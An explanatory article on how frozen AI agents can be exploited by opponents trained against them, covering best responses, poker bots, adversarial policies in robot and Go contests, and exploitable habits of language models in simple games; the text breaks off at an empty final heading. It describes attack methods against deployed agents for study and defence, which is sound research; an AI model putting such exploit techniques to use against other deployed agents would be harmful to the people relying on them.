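# Opponents Trained Against a Known AI Agent: How Exploitable Are Deployed Agents?

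## What does it mean to train an opponent against one agent?

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and responds to the result. Agents play poker and Go, control simulated robots, trade, and increasingly make strategic decisions for the people who deploy them. Many of them deal with parties whose interests differ from their own, such as an opposing player, a rival bidder or another driver at a junction. Developers tend to judge an agent by its average results against many such parties, but that average gives little information about how the agent will perform against an opponent that has prepared specifically for it.

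An opponent can prepare for a deployed agent because the agent behaves in much the same way for everyone who meets it. The opponent can study the agent, practise against it and train a second program solely to do well against it. The agent under study is the *target agent* (many papers call it the victim), and a policy trained or designed to beat it is a *counter-policy*. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, points out that users who hand decisions to the same language model may all inherit its strategic habits, so experience against one copy could help an opponent against the others. Learning those habits becomes more worthwhile as more people adopt the model. Foster leaves open whether opponents that adapt learn to exploit them.

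### Policies, rewards and self-play

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions from what it observes. The rule may involve chance, as in "bluff one time in five with this hand," or not, as in "always fold." In *reinforcement learning*, the agent receives a numerical *reward* as it acts, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state before acting again. The environment is everything outside the agent, which can include other people and programs.

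In a *two-player zero-sum game*, such as chess, Go or two-player poker, whatever one player wins the other loses. An agent learning such a game needs an opponent, and the most convenient one is a copy of itself. This kind of training is called *self-play*. Brown and Sandholm (2019) used it to compute the core strategy of Pluribus, a program that defeated elite professionals at six-player poker. Pluribus began by playing at random and gradually learned to beat earlier versions of itself, with no human games as input.

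Self-play removes many of an agent's weaknesses. If one copy of the agent finds a trick that works, it starts winning with it, and further training teaches the other copy to resist. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore expect that self-play will already have found most of the easy exploits. The weaknesses that survive lie in situations that copies of the agent seldom create for one another. An outsider with a different style, or no recognisable style, may create those situations constantly.

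### How a frozen agent becomes part of the environment

When two agents learn at the same time, each one's improvement changes the other's task, which makes the problem hard. Most reinforcement learning theory assumes an environment with fixed rules. Training an opponent against one agent depends on the target no longer learning, because that assumption then holds again for the opponent.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, give the standard formulation. They start from a two-player *Markov game*, which has a set of states and moves from one to the next according to both players' actions. In slightly simplified notation, let *s* be the current state, *a* the opponent's action and *b* the target's action. A transition function T(s, a, b) gives the probabilities of each possible next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, b, s′) gives the opponent's reward. Now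 fix the target's policy π. The opponent no longer faces a second decision-maker, only a source of actions *b* with fixed probabilities in each state, and those probabilities can be folded into the rules:

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b) and R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′), where b is drawn from π(· | s)

The opponent chooses actions to maximise the expected sum of γᵗ R′ over time steps t, where the discount factor γ makes early rewards count somewhat more than late ones. This is an ordinary single-agent task because the target agent is part of the environment, as gravity and friction are for a robot learning to walk.

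Any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train the opponent, which needs no theory of why the target fails. The opponent has to learn by playing, because T′ contains the target's unknown policy and can't be worked out from the rules of the game alone.

A frozen target always uses the same rule to turn observations and memory into actions. It may still randomise, and it may remember what happened earlier in the same game. Several of the agents that Gleave and colleagues attacked had networks with this kind of memory.

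*Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes an early experiment of this type, in which Littman trained four policies to play a simplified two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid, then held each one fixed and trained a "challenger" against it. Two policies, trained with Q-learning, a standard single-agent method, won 99.4% and 99.5% of their games against a player who moved at random, but none against their challengers. The other two, trained with a variant that prepares for the worst possible opponent, won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their challengers. They each won 99.3% against the random player, almost the same as the Q-learning policies, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference. The variant did better against challengers largely because its policies can choose moves at random, whereas Q-learning produces policies that always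 make the same move in the same position, and every predictable attack in this game has a perfect defence.

Developers have good reasons to freeze an agent. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems standardly validate a model and then stop changing it, so that retraining cannot introduce faults that nobody has checked for. Pluribus also played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. But freezing a model also lets somebody practise against it while it stays the same.

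### Best response and exploitability

The *best response* to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it. In two-player zero-sum games, the *minimax value* is a natural baseline for judging how bad a best response is for the target. It is the amount a player can secure on average even against the strongest opponent, provided that players may randomise. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that a single such value exists when each player picks once from a finite list of options, and the result extends to the longer games considered here.

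*Exploitability* is the distance between the two. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v*

Here σ ranges over every policy the opponent could adopt, u(σ, π) is the opponent's average earnings from playing σ against the target's policy π, and v* is the opponent's minimax value, which is what it would earn if both sides played perfectly. Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only when no opponent can earn more than v* against the target. It is measured in the game's own units, such as chips per hand. A trained counter-policy may not be the true best response, so its earnings above v* give only a lower bound on the target's exploitability.

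Some definitions of exploitability, including Murphy's and the one Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) use in *Approximate Exploitability*, average over both seats, which matters in games where moving first is an advantage. Timbers and colleagues also warn against reading exploitability as a measure of skill. A strong chess program with one hidden losing line and a program that resigns every game are equally exploitable, since a best response beats each every time, even though the first is much better at chess.

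### A worked example: rock, paper, scissors

Suppose a target agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The opponent's average scores are then as follows.

| Opponent always plays | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
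| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

Any mixture of the three moves scores a weighted average of the last column, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. The game's minimax value is zero, so the target's exploitability is 0.25 points a round. Over a hundred rounds, the paper player should finish 25 points ahead on average, give or take about eight.

The same target breaks even against an opponent that mixes the three moves evenly, because the last column averages to zero. It would also break even against a large group of opponents in which those who favor rock, paper and scissors were equally common. A developer who saw only these results could not distinguish this agent from a perfect one.

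Foster's experiments include a case where an average concealed a habit. They used matching pennies, a game with two options in which one player wants the choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In the symmetric version, perfect play means choosing each option half the time. The open-weight model Gemma 4, playing the matching role and reasoning before each answer, chose each option exactly half the time when its replies were pooled. But Foster had varied the order in which the prompt listed the options, and the model picked the first-listed one in all 1,440 replies, so an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

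Language models have done badly at rock, paper, scissors itself. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that saw the model's probabilities for its next move and countered the most likely one. The larger model lost 67% of rounds and won 17% after Meta trained it to follow instructions; before that training, it lost 49% and won 34%. A player choosing each move with equal probability would have broken even on average. Those models are old by now, but some newer ones have a similar weakness. Foster tested six newer models at matching pennies and gave them a random-number tool. Against four of them, an opponent could still earn an estimated 4 to 14% more than its equilibrium payoff. For the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, the estimated gain was statistically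 indistinguishable from zero.

The counter-policy in the table is more exploitable than the agent it exploits. Someone who always plays paper loses every round to someone who always plays scissors, so the counter-policy's exploitability is 1, four times that of its target. An opponent can reduce this risk by playing paper half the time and choosing evenly among the three moves the rest of the time. This halves both its gain from the target, to 0.125 a round, and its exploitability, to 0.5. More complex games can offer a better trade-off. In a small form of poker called Leduc hold'em, Li and Huang computed a response that assumed the other player would follow its known habits only half the time and might do anything otherwise. Against one flawed player, this response captured 46% of the best response's gain with only 6% of the best response's exploitability.

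The players in the example also form a circle, in which always-paper beats the target, the target beats always-scissors (by 0.25 a round), and always-scissors beats always-paper. This pattern is called *non-transitivity*, and it means that no ranking from best to worst can describe the three players. People expect it in rock, paper, scissors, but not in football or Go, where professionals reliably beat amateurs.

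An *adversarial policy* is a counter-policy that wins by provoking its target's mistakes, without general skill. Wang and colleagues test for this using non-transitivity: the counter-policy beats the target, the target beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the counter-policy. The test excludes counter-policies that win because they are better players, such as a stronger Go program produced by longer training, which would hardly count as an attack. Gleave and colleagues found adversarial policies in simulated robot contests, and Wang and colleagues found them against a superhuman Go program.

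### What the opponent can see and do

How hard it is to find a counter-policy depends on the opponent's access to the target. With *black-box access*, the opponent sees only the target's actions. Gleave and colleagues worked under this restriction but allowed unlimited practice games, which is more than an opponent could expect outside a simulator. With *grey-box access*, the opponent can also run the target's network on inputs of its choosing. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary this access, and they point out that anyone who can run a copy of the agent has it, whether the agent is open-source or commercial. Before each move, the opponent can use the copy to predict the target's replies and search ahead. With *white-box access*, the opponent has the network's weights, the numbers set by training. It could, for instance, start its own training from the target's network instead of from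 scratch.

Published labels are not always consistent. West and Potts call their program's access black-box, although it read the model's probabilities for each prompt, not just its moves. When comparing results, it is safer to check what the opponent could observe than to rely on the label.

An opponent without a copy of the target can still train against a *surrogate*, an imitation of the target. The attack then works only if what the opponent learns *transfers* to the real agent. Wang and colleagues treat success against an agent that the adversary never saw in training as an extreme case of black-box attack.

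Private practice also lets a player experiment without risking the match. A player who must discover an opponent's flaws during the match risks losses with every experiment, and small flaws take a long time to show up in the record. Brown and Sandholm judged in 2019 that methods for learning to exploit an opponent during play needed too many hands to compete with human ability outside small games. Practicing against a copy beforehand removes that limit, since losses there use up only computing time.

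Researchers usually assume that the opponent can act only as an ordinary participant. Much earlier work on attacking trained agents let the attacker alter the agent's input directly, for instance by changing pixels in an image. Gleave and colleagues ruled this out as unrealistic in most settings. For example, another driver can change what a self-driving vehicle's camera records by moving a car, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

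### Where safe play exists, and where it does not

In two-player zero-sum games, an agent could in principle protect itself against a trained opponent by playing its part of a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing policy alone. A player who follows an equilibrium policy cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent knows or does, as long as the rules favour neither side or the players take turns in each seat. This is because the opponent can harm the player only by earning more for itself, and an equilibrium policy limits what the opponent can earn. Brown and Sandholm note that if the two players independently compute different equilibria, their policies still form an equilibrium together.

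The guarantee means forgoing some winnings against weak opponents. Playing rock, paper and scissors equally often only breaks even on average, even against the rock-heavy agent in the table. An equilibrium policy forgoes less in complex games, because opponents make errors that cost them money even when the policy makes no attempt to exploit them. The larger obstacle is that perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, any real Go program must have weak spots, however hard they are to find.

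With more than two players, the guarantee fails. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Every arrangement with equal spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium alone and plays its part in it, the players will probably not end up evenly spaced, and some will do badly. In its announcement of Pluribus, Facebook AI said more generally that a player can lose in games with more than two players even while following an exact equilibrium strategy. Requiring the payoffs to sum to zero does not restore the guarantee. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) explains that any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a dummy player who makes no choices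 and whose payoff offsets the other two.

The guarantee can fail even with only two players if their interests are partly shared. Chicken, a standard example that Murphy works through, is a crude model of driving. Two cars head towards each other, and each driver stays on course or swerves. If both swerve, each gets 6. If one stays and the other swerves, the one who stays gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both stay, they crash and get 0. In one equilibrium, each driver stays on course with probability one third and earns 4.67 on average. If a target agent follows that policy and its opponent always stays, the opponent still averages 4.67, but the target's average falls to 1.33. Always swerving would guarantee the target at least 2. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) makes the general point that equilibrium policies and policies with the best worst case coincide in two-player zero-sum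 games but can differ in other games.

Always swerving is cautious, but it is also the easiest policy to exploit. An opponent who knows about it stays on course every time and scores 7 instead of the 6 it would get if both swerved. Bargaining often has a similar structure. Buyer and seller both prefer a deal to no deal but disagree about the price, and an agent known to concede whenever talks might collapse encourages the other side to make hard demands. Gleave and colleagues restricted their experiments to zero-sum games for this reason, remarking that in driving even the optimal policy may be exploitable.

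A single exploitability figure is not enough when a game isn't zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's gain equals the target's loss, so one number measures both. In Chicken, an opponent that drives straight against an agent that always swerves gains 1 point compared with mutual swerving, while the agent loses 4.

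## How is exploitability measured?

Developers usually compare game-playing agents using tournaments or ratings computed from wins and losses. Timbers and colleagues point out that such results depend on the assumed population of opponents, and that Elo ratings, best known from chess, become unreliable when results are non-transitive. Exploitability instead depends on how an agent does against a single opponent, the best response, which is probably not among the tournament's entrants.

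Most of the evidence on this point comes from computer poker. Each hand of Texas hold'em opens with forced bets. The larger one is called the big blind, and the poker results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb). A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb. Professionals use the rule of thumb that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb.

Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, computed the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The programs played heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat three of the others by 7 mbb or less, but it was exploitable for 300 mbb, while those three were exploitable for 135, 141 and 237. PULPO, which won the separate event for total winnings against all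 entrants, was exploitable for 399.

### Exact best responses

To compute a best response exactly, a program works backwards from every possible ending of the game. It weights the payoff at each ending by the probability that chance and the target's known policy would lead there. Moving towards the start, it adds up the values of the branches wherever the target or the dealer acts, and keeps the most valuable action wherever the opponent acts. The opponent can't see the target's cards, so it must choose one action for all the hands the target might hold. The value at the start of the game is what the best response earns.

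Exploitability is easy to compute in a small game. Leduc hold'em, which Li and Huang used, has only 288 distinct decision situations. Limit hold'em has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, and a computer examining three billion of them a second would need ten years to visit them all. Johanson and colleagues cut the computation to about a day on 72 processors. Their program followed only the events that both players can see and handled all 1,326 possible private hands together at each point, which they estimate made it 110 times faster. Treating hands that differ only in their suits as equivalent made the remaining task 21.5 times smaller. They also found a faster way to compare hands at the end of play, and they split the game into 24,570 parts that separate processors could solve.

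Exact measurement revealed a fault in how developers trained these programs. Limit hold'em was then too large to solve, so developers solved an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar hands as identical, and used the solution in the real game. Johanson and colleagues tracked two programs through this training. The programs' exploitability in the real game fell quickly at first and then rose slowly, even though they kept getting closer to perfect play in the abstraction. Measuring exploitability only in the abstraction would have missed this rise.

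In 2015, a team at the University of Alberta announced that it had essentially solved limit hold'em. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, describe the resulting program, Cepheus, which took 68.5 days to compute on a cluster of 200 machines. Its exploitability is 0.986 mbb. They chose 1 mbb as the threshold for calling the game solved by imagining somebody who plays the best response without error, 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds (one standard deviation), so over that lifetime the average result per hand would be uncertain by

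1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or about 1 mbb.

Even after a lifetime of perfect exploitation, the opponent would have about a one-in-twenty chance of being behind.

Bowling and colleagues also had Cepheus play a million games against each of several earlier programs whose exploitability they knew. They ran each game twice, with the seats exchanged.

| Program | Loss to a best response (mbb) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) |
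|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 11 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat human professionals in 2008, but a best response would have won 235 mbb a hand against it. Cepheus, an almost perfect player, won only 22. Playing against an almost perfect player is therefore a poor way to find an agent's weaknesses, because such a player's strategy limits its own losses and doesn't target its opponent's errors. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better against Cepheus than Polaris had, although it was nearly twice as exploitable. CFR-BR used the same abstraction as Hyperborean 2011, but its training minimised exploitability in the real game. This made it about two thirds less exploitable than Hyperborean 2011, with no clear difference in the result against Cepheus.

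These figures measure what a target could lose to an opponent that knows its complete policy. An opponent with limited access may win much less. Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an adversary without complete knowledge of the policy could win the full 135 mbb from the least exploitable program of 2010.

### Local best response

In no-limit hold'em, players can bet any number of their chips. The version used in the competition has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for any computer to work backwards through. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) proposed a shortcut called *local best response* (LBR), which plays against the target and looks only one action ahead.

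LBR keeps a probability for every private hand the target could hold. At first, all hands that don't contain any of LBR's own cards are equally likely. Whenever the target acts, LBR multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the target would have acted that way with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the target would raise with a pair of aces but almost never with a seven and a two, a raise makes aces far more likely. LBR needs grey-box access for this because it uses the target's action probabilities for hands the target doesn't hold.

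It then values each available action on the assumption that both players will make no further bets. Let P be the chips in the pot, c the cost of calling and w the chance of beating the hands the target might hold. For a bet of a further *a* chips, let f be the chance that the target folds and w′ the chance of beating the hands with which it would stay in. Folding is worth 0, and the other values are:

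call: w·P − (1 − w)·c

bet: f·P + (1 − f)·[w′·(P + a) − (1 − w′)·(c + a)]

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, LBR faces no bet, and its chance of winning is 40%. Checking is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the target fold half the time, and LBR would beat the remaining hands 30% of the time, the bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 4.5 chips. LBR therefore bets, even though it will probably lose if the target calls.

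Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against two older competition programs and against Slumbot and Act1, which had placed second and third in 2016. Matches among that year's top three were all decided by less than 24 mbb. Against LBR, all four programs lost more than 3,180 mbb a hand (with 97.5% confidence), over four times what they would have lost by folding every hand. LBR made most of these gains using only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot, and betting everything. The main cause was card abstraction, meaning that the programs treated groups of similar hands as identical, while LBR knew exactly which cards it held.

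### Learned best responses

LBR's assumption that betting will stop makes sense only in poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns to estimate how well the opponent will do from each position, so their method, ISMCTS-BR, can be applied to many other games. It adapts the training procedure of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go through self-play. To choose a move, the opponent samples what the target might be hiding, using the same kind of updating as LBR. It then plays out possible continuations, taking the target's replies from the target's own policy, and favours moves that have led to good positions. The results of finished games train the network, which improves the next search. In chess or Go, where neither side has hidden information, the sampling step is unnecessary.

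If the target is slow to run or reveals only its moves, the opponent can search using an imitation of the target instead. This weakens the counter-policy, but its winnings against the real target are still evidence of exploitability.

Before relying on a learned best response, researchers can test the method on targets for which they know the right answer. In limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues recovered between 89% and 100% of the exact best response's winnings against players following simple rules such as "always call". In no-limit hold'em, their method won 47.9 big blinds a hand from a player that chose between calling and raising at random, while the best LBR result was 24.4. LBR did slightly better against a limit player that always calls, because its assumption about future betting is exactly right for that player. The learned method's generality requires a lot of computing power,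 with each experiment using roughly 128 of Google's specialised TPU chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

The method also found weaknesses in strong agents. Wang and colleagues, who later attacked the Go program KataGo in a similar way, summarise its results against a replica of AlphaZero playing Go. The learned opponent won 90% of games when the replica chose its moves without search, and 65% when it used 800 search visits per move. No opponent could average more than 50% against a perfect player when alternating colours, so the replica was exploitable even with search.

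### Why every such figure is a lower bound

Exploitability is defined by a maximum over all possible opponents, and any particular opponent σ′, however researchers found it, is one of the candidates. Hence, with π as the target's policy and v* as the minimax value,

u(σ′, π) − v* ≤ exploitability(π).

LBR and ISMCTS-BR produce legal strategies, so neither can earn more on average than the true best response. If a trained opponent wins 3,000 mbb a hand, the target's exploitability is at least 3,000 mbb a hand, apart from the luck of the cards. Lisý and Bowling allowed for that luck by playing 100,000 hands with the seats exchanged. In many games nobody knows v*, but it averages to zero if the players take turns in each seat.

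The inequality gives no upper limit. An opponent may win nothing because the target is sound or because the opponent searched badly. Lisý and Bowling found a case of bad searching when they tested a program that used complete information about its cards but considered only a few bet sizes. When LBR had to use those same bet sizes, it lost 536 mbb a hand, although a full best response under the same restriction would have won 90. When LBR could use other bet sizes, it won 2,403. Someone who ran only the first test might have concluded that the program was safe.

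Giving the search more options can reduce its winnings. LBR won 619 mbb from one of the older programs when it could choose among 56 bet sizes from the start of each hand. It won 5,062 mbb when it had to check or call in the first two betting rounds and could use the same bet sizes only after that. LBR is greedy, and when it could make large bets early, it tended to do so before it had much information about the target's cards.

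Comparing two lower bounds is therefore a weak way to rank agents. The agent with the lower figure may be harder to exploit, or the search may have been worse at finding its weaknesses. Developers can reduce this problem by running several different searches on each agent, reporting the largest gain found, and testing every search on targets with known weaknesses. Only a complete calculation, as for Cepheus, or a mathematical proof can show that no better exploit exists.

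### Fresh exploiters against frozen agents

Recent studies often measure exploitability by freezing a finished agent and training a new opponent against it from scratch. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, reports such a test on FightLadder, a platform for two-player fighting video games. The new opponents, or exploiters, trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, until they stopped improving. Stopping early would understate the frozen agent's weakness. Every frozen policy lost to its exploiter. Like Littman's soccer challengers, the exploiters need only practice games, so the test is practical in games where LBR would be useless. Researchers have also begun to train opponents against language-model agents, with profit as the reward.

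Another approach is to search for situations in which the agent plays badly. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a method called MADRID to test TiZero, an agent already trained to play a football video game. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the position of the ball, then repeatedly alters the starting positions of play. For each cell, it keeps the starting positions with the highest estimated *regret*, which is roughly how much better a reference policy would have done than TiZero from the same start. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. The search produces a map of where an agent plays badly, which a single exploitability figure can't provide. It does not show that an opponent could steer a normal match into those positions, so regret found this way is not a lower bound on exploitability.

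### The price of specialising

A best response can do badly against every opponent except its target. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how badly in limit hold'em. They typically watched each target play five million hands, recorded how often it took each action, and computed a best response to that record in an abstraction of the game. They had each target play a crude opponent that called and raised with equal probability, because this led the target into a wide range of situations. Self-play would have required considerably more hands.

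The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 mbb a hand from it. The same best response lost every match against seven other programs, by an average of 472 mbb a hand. A near-equilibrium program won only 93 mbb a hand from A60 but lost to none of the others.

*Restricted Nash responses*, which the same paper introduced, are a compromise between a pure best response and equilibrium play. The counter-policy's designer assumes that the target follows its recorded habits with probability p and otherwise may do anything, including whatever hurts the counter-policy most. The designer then computes an equilibrium of this modified game. The result is a pure best response when p = 1 and ordinary equilibrium play when p = 0. For values in between, no policy that is at least as safe can earn more from the recorded habits. Li and Huang's response for Leduc hold'em is a restricted Nash response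 with p = 0.5.

In the next table, the restricted responses use values of p that limit their own exploitability to about 100 mbb. The averages cover all eight programs, including the target.

| Target | Best response: won from target (mbb) | Best response: average (mbb) | Restricted response: won from target (mbb) | Restricted response: average (mbb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | +78 |
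| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | +46 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | +43 |

The restricted response to A60 gave up almost three quarters of the profit, largely because the safety limit was tight. The first steps from a pure best response towards safety reduced profit only slightly but removed a large part of the counter-policy's own exploitability.

An opponent's choice between a pure best response and a restricted response depends on how sure it is of meeting the agent it trained against. A pure best response is right for measuring exploitability, because the tester knows exactly which agent it faces. An outsider may face an updated version. Two of the programs in the 2007 experiments, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long they had been trained. The best response to S1399 won 75 mbb from S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 won. With restricted responses, training against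 the wrong program reduced winnings by only 6 mbb, from 111 to 105.

Restricted responses also worked against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling built an adaptive player that chose among four stored counter-policies according to how well each was doing, and entered it in 1,000-hand matches against two competition programs that had not been used in its design. The player won more from them than the near-equilibrium program did when its counter-policies were restricted responses, but it performed poorly when they were pure best responses.

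## Can a clumsy opponent beat a skilled agent?

A counter-policy can win without playing the game well. In the 2019 experiments by Gleave and colleagues, simulated robots that lay on the ground beat opponents that had learned to run and kick through hundreds of millions of steps of self-play. Later researchers tried similar attacks in video games, team contests and simulated traffic, with mixed results.

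### Robots that win by falling over

The contests took place in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using games and trained agents that Bansal and colleagues released in 2018. Each agent moves the joints of one robot body and observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, along with the position of its opponent's joints. In *You Shall Not Pass*, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line behind a humanoid blocker, which wins if the runner fails. *Kick and Defend* is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids share a round arena, and a player wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

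The targets had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, each playing against randomly chosen earlier versions of its opponent. Gleave and colleagues froze each target and trained adversaries against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long. They used PPO, the same standard algorithm as in the FightLadder test, and gave the adversary black-box access. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie, so it got no direct reward for falling over. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. They trained five adversaries for each target, from different random starting points, and reported the best one's results over 1,000 games.

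In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker from the original release stopped the runner in 47% of games. The adversary stopped it in 86% without standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without being touched. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend doesn't stand up either.

To check whether the runner would have failed against any odd opponent it had never met, the researchers tried opponents that moved at random and opponents that did not move at all. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in Sumo, so strangeness alone was not enough. In Kick and Defend they won as many as 30 to 50% of games, which means that some kickers often failed without any interference, so the adversary's wins in that game are weaker evidence.

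The tactic was harder to use in Sumo Humans, where a player that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre of the arena. One target fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against two other targets, less often than the best normal opponents did.

### Blinding the runner

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues hid it from the runner by replacing the runner's readings of its opponent's position with a fixed value, typical of where a blocker stands at the start of a game. They changed nothing else about the runner and used the same adversary. The table gives the share of games that the blocker won.

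| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Runner does not see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner does better against a normal blocker when it can see, but far better against the adversary when it is blinded. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversary, so the adversary's success must depend on what the runner observes. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, the blinded runner would have collided with it and lost as well. The result also shows that the runner had all the physical skill it needed to win. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information, because it could ignore whatever was useless, but the runner had not learned to ignore a robot on the floor.

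The researchers also recorded each target network's activations, the outputs of its internal units, during games against different opponents. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games against one normal opponent, then calculated how probable the other games' activations were under that model. The adversaries produced the least probable activations, which fits the idea that they push the target into states its training did not cover. But the opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as improbable, and it hardly ever won at You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo Humans, even other normal opponents produced activations as improbable as the random opponent's. Unusual activations therefore can't explain the attack by themselves. The masking test is better evidence about the cause because it removes only the suspected cause.

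Gleave and colleagues suspected that a target is easier to attack when its opponent controls a larger share of its input. An Ant's joint positions make up 15 of the numbers its opponent observes, compared with 24 for a Humanoid, and the adversaries won much less often in Sumo Ants. This fits the hypothesis, but the two bodies also differ in other ways. For example, an Ant has four legs and is harder to topple, so it may have had fewer ways to defeat itself.

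### Accurate observations, bad decisions

The runner's sensors worked perfectly throughout. This separates the attack from the older and larger body of research in which the attacker tampers with what an agent observes. *CIVA* (2026), which concerns agents that act on images, sets out a typical method of that kind. At each time step t, the attacker adds a change δₜ to the agent's observation, under the limit that no single number in it changes by more than ε. The attacker is itself a trained policy, and its objective is

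maximise the expected value of −(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T), subject to |δₜ| ≤ ε at every step,

where rₜ is the target's reward. The mathematics resembles that of an adversarial policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) shows that when the agent's policy is fixed, an optimal tampering strategy exists, and a learning algorithm can look for it. The difference lies in the attacker's available actions. A tampering attacker can produce any false observation within ε of the true one. An adversarial policy can produce only true observations, but these may be as far from normal as the rules and physics allow.

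The two attacks therefore require different access. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out that an attacker would have to break into the game server to alter what an agent sees in an online game, whereas anybody can enter the game with a trained opponent. The two attacks also require different defences. An agent that tolerates small errors in its inputs may still fail against an opponent lying on the floor, because the agent's readings are correct but very different from the usual ones. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) accordingly reviews adversarial policies separately from attacks on observations. It also notes that even agents built to withstand tampering have remained vulnerable to some forms of it.

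### A repaired target and a new adversary

Gleave and colleagues tried to fix the runner's weakness by fine-tuning it (continuing its training) against the adversary that had beaten it. The adversary's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner became much worse against the normal blocker. When each training game instead used either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random, the runner did about as well against the adversary and lost much less of its skill against the normal blocker. The normal blocker then won 57% of games, up from just under half before fine-tuning.

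The researchers next trained new adversaries against the fine-tuned runners. These won at least as often as the first adversary had before fine-tuning, and they also beat the original runner. Unlike the first adversary, they tripped the runner by lying flat on the ground. The researchers found this somewhat encouraging, because the new adversaries had to interfere physically and could no longer win by confusion alone. They proposed training against a growing pool of opponents. Still, the fine-tuned runner was about as vulnerable as before, because an adversary could learn to beat it in another short training run.

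Wu and colleagues found more severe forgetting. After retraining against the team's adversary, a runner won more than 95% of games against it but only 16% against an ordinary blocker. They suspected this was because the retraining had included no ordinary opponents. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) retrained a runner with equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary games. It won 59% of games against an ordinary blocker, compared with 60% before retraining. A larger share of adversarial games generally made targets more robust but worse at ordinary play, and the best balance varied from game to game.

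The protection a target gained from retraining also depended on which adversary it faced. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a target that had retrained against an adversary made with the 2019 method avoided defeat in 87% of games against that adversary, but in only 4% against a stronger one trained by Guo and colleagues. Retraining against the stronger adversary protected the target from both. These adversaries were all trained against the original target, so the tests don't show how a retrained target would do against an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Gleave and colleagues' results suggest that it might do badly.

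### How reliable is the attack?

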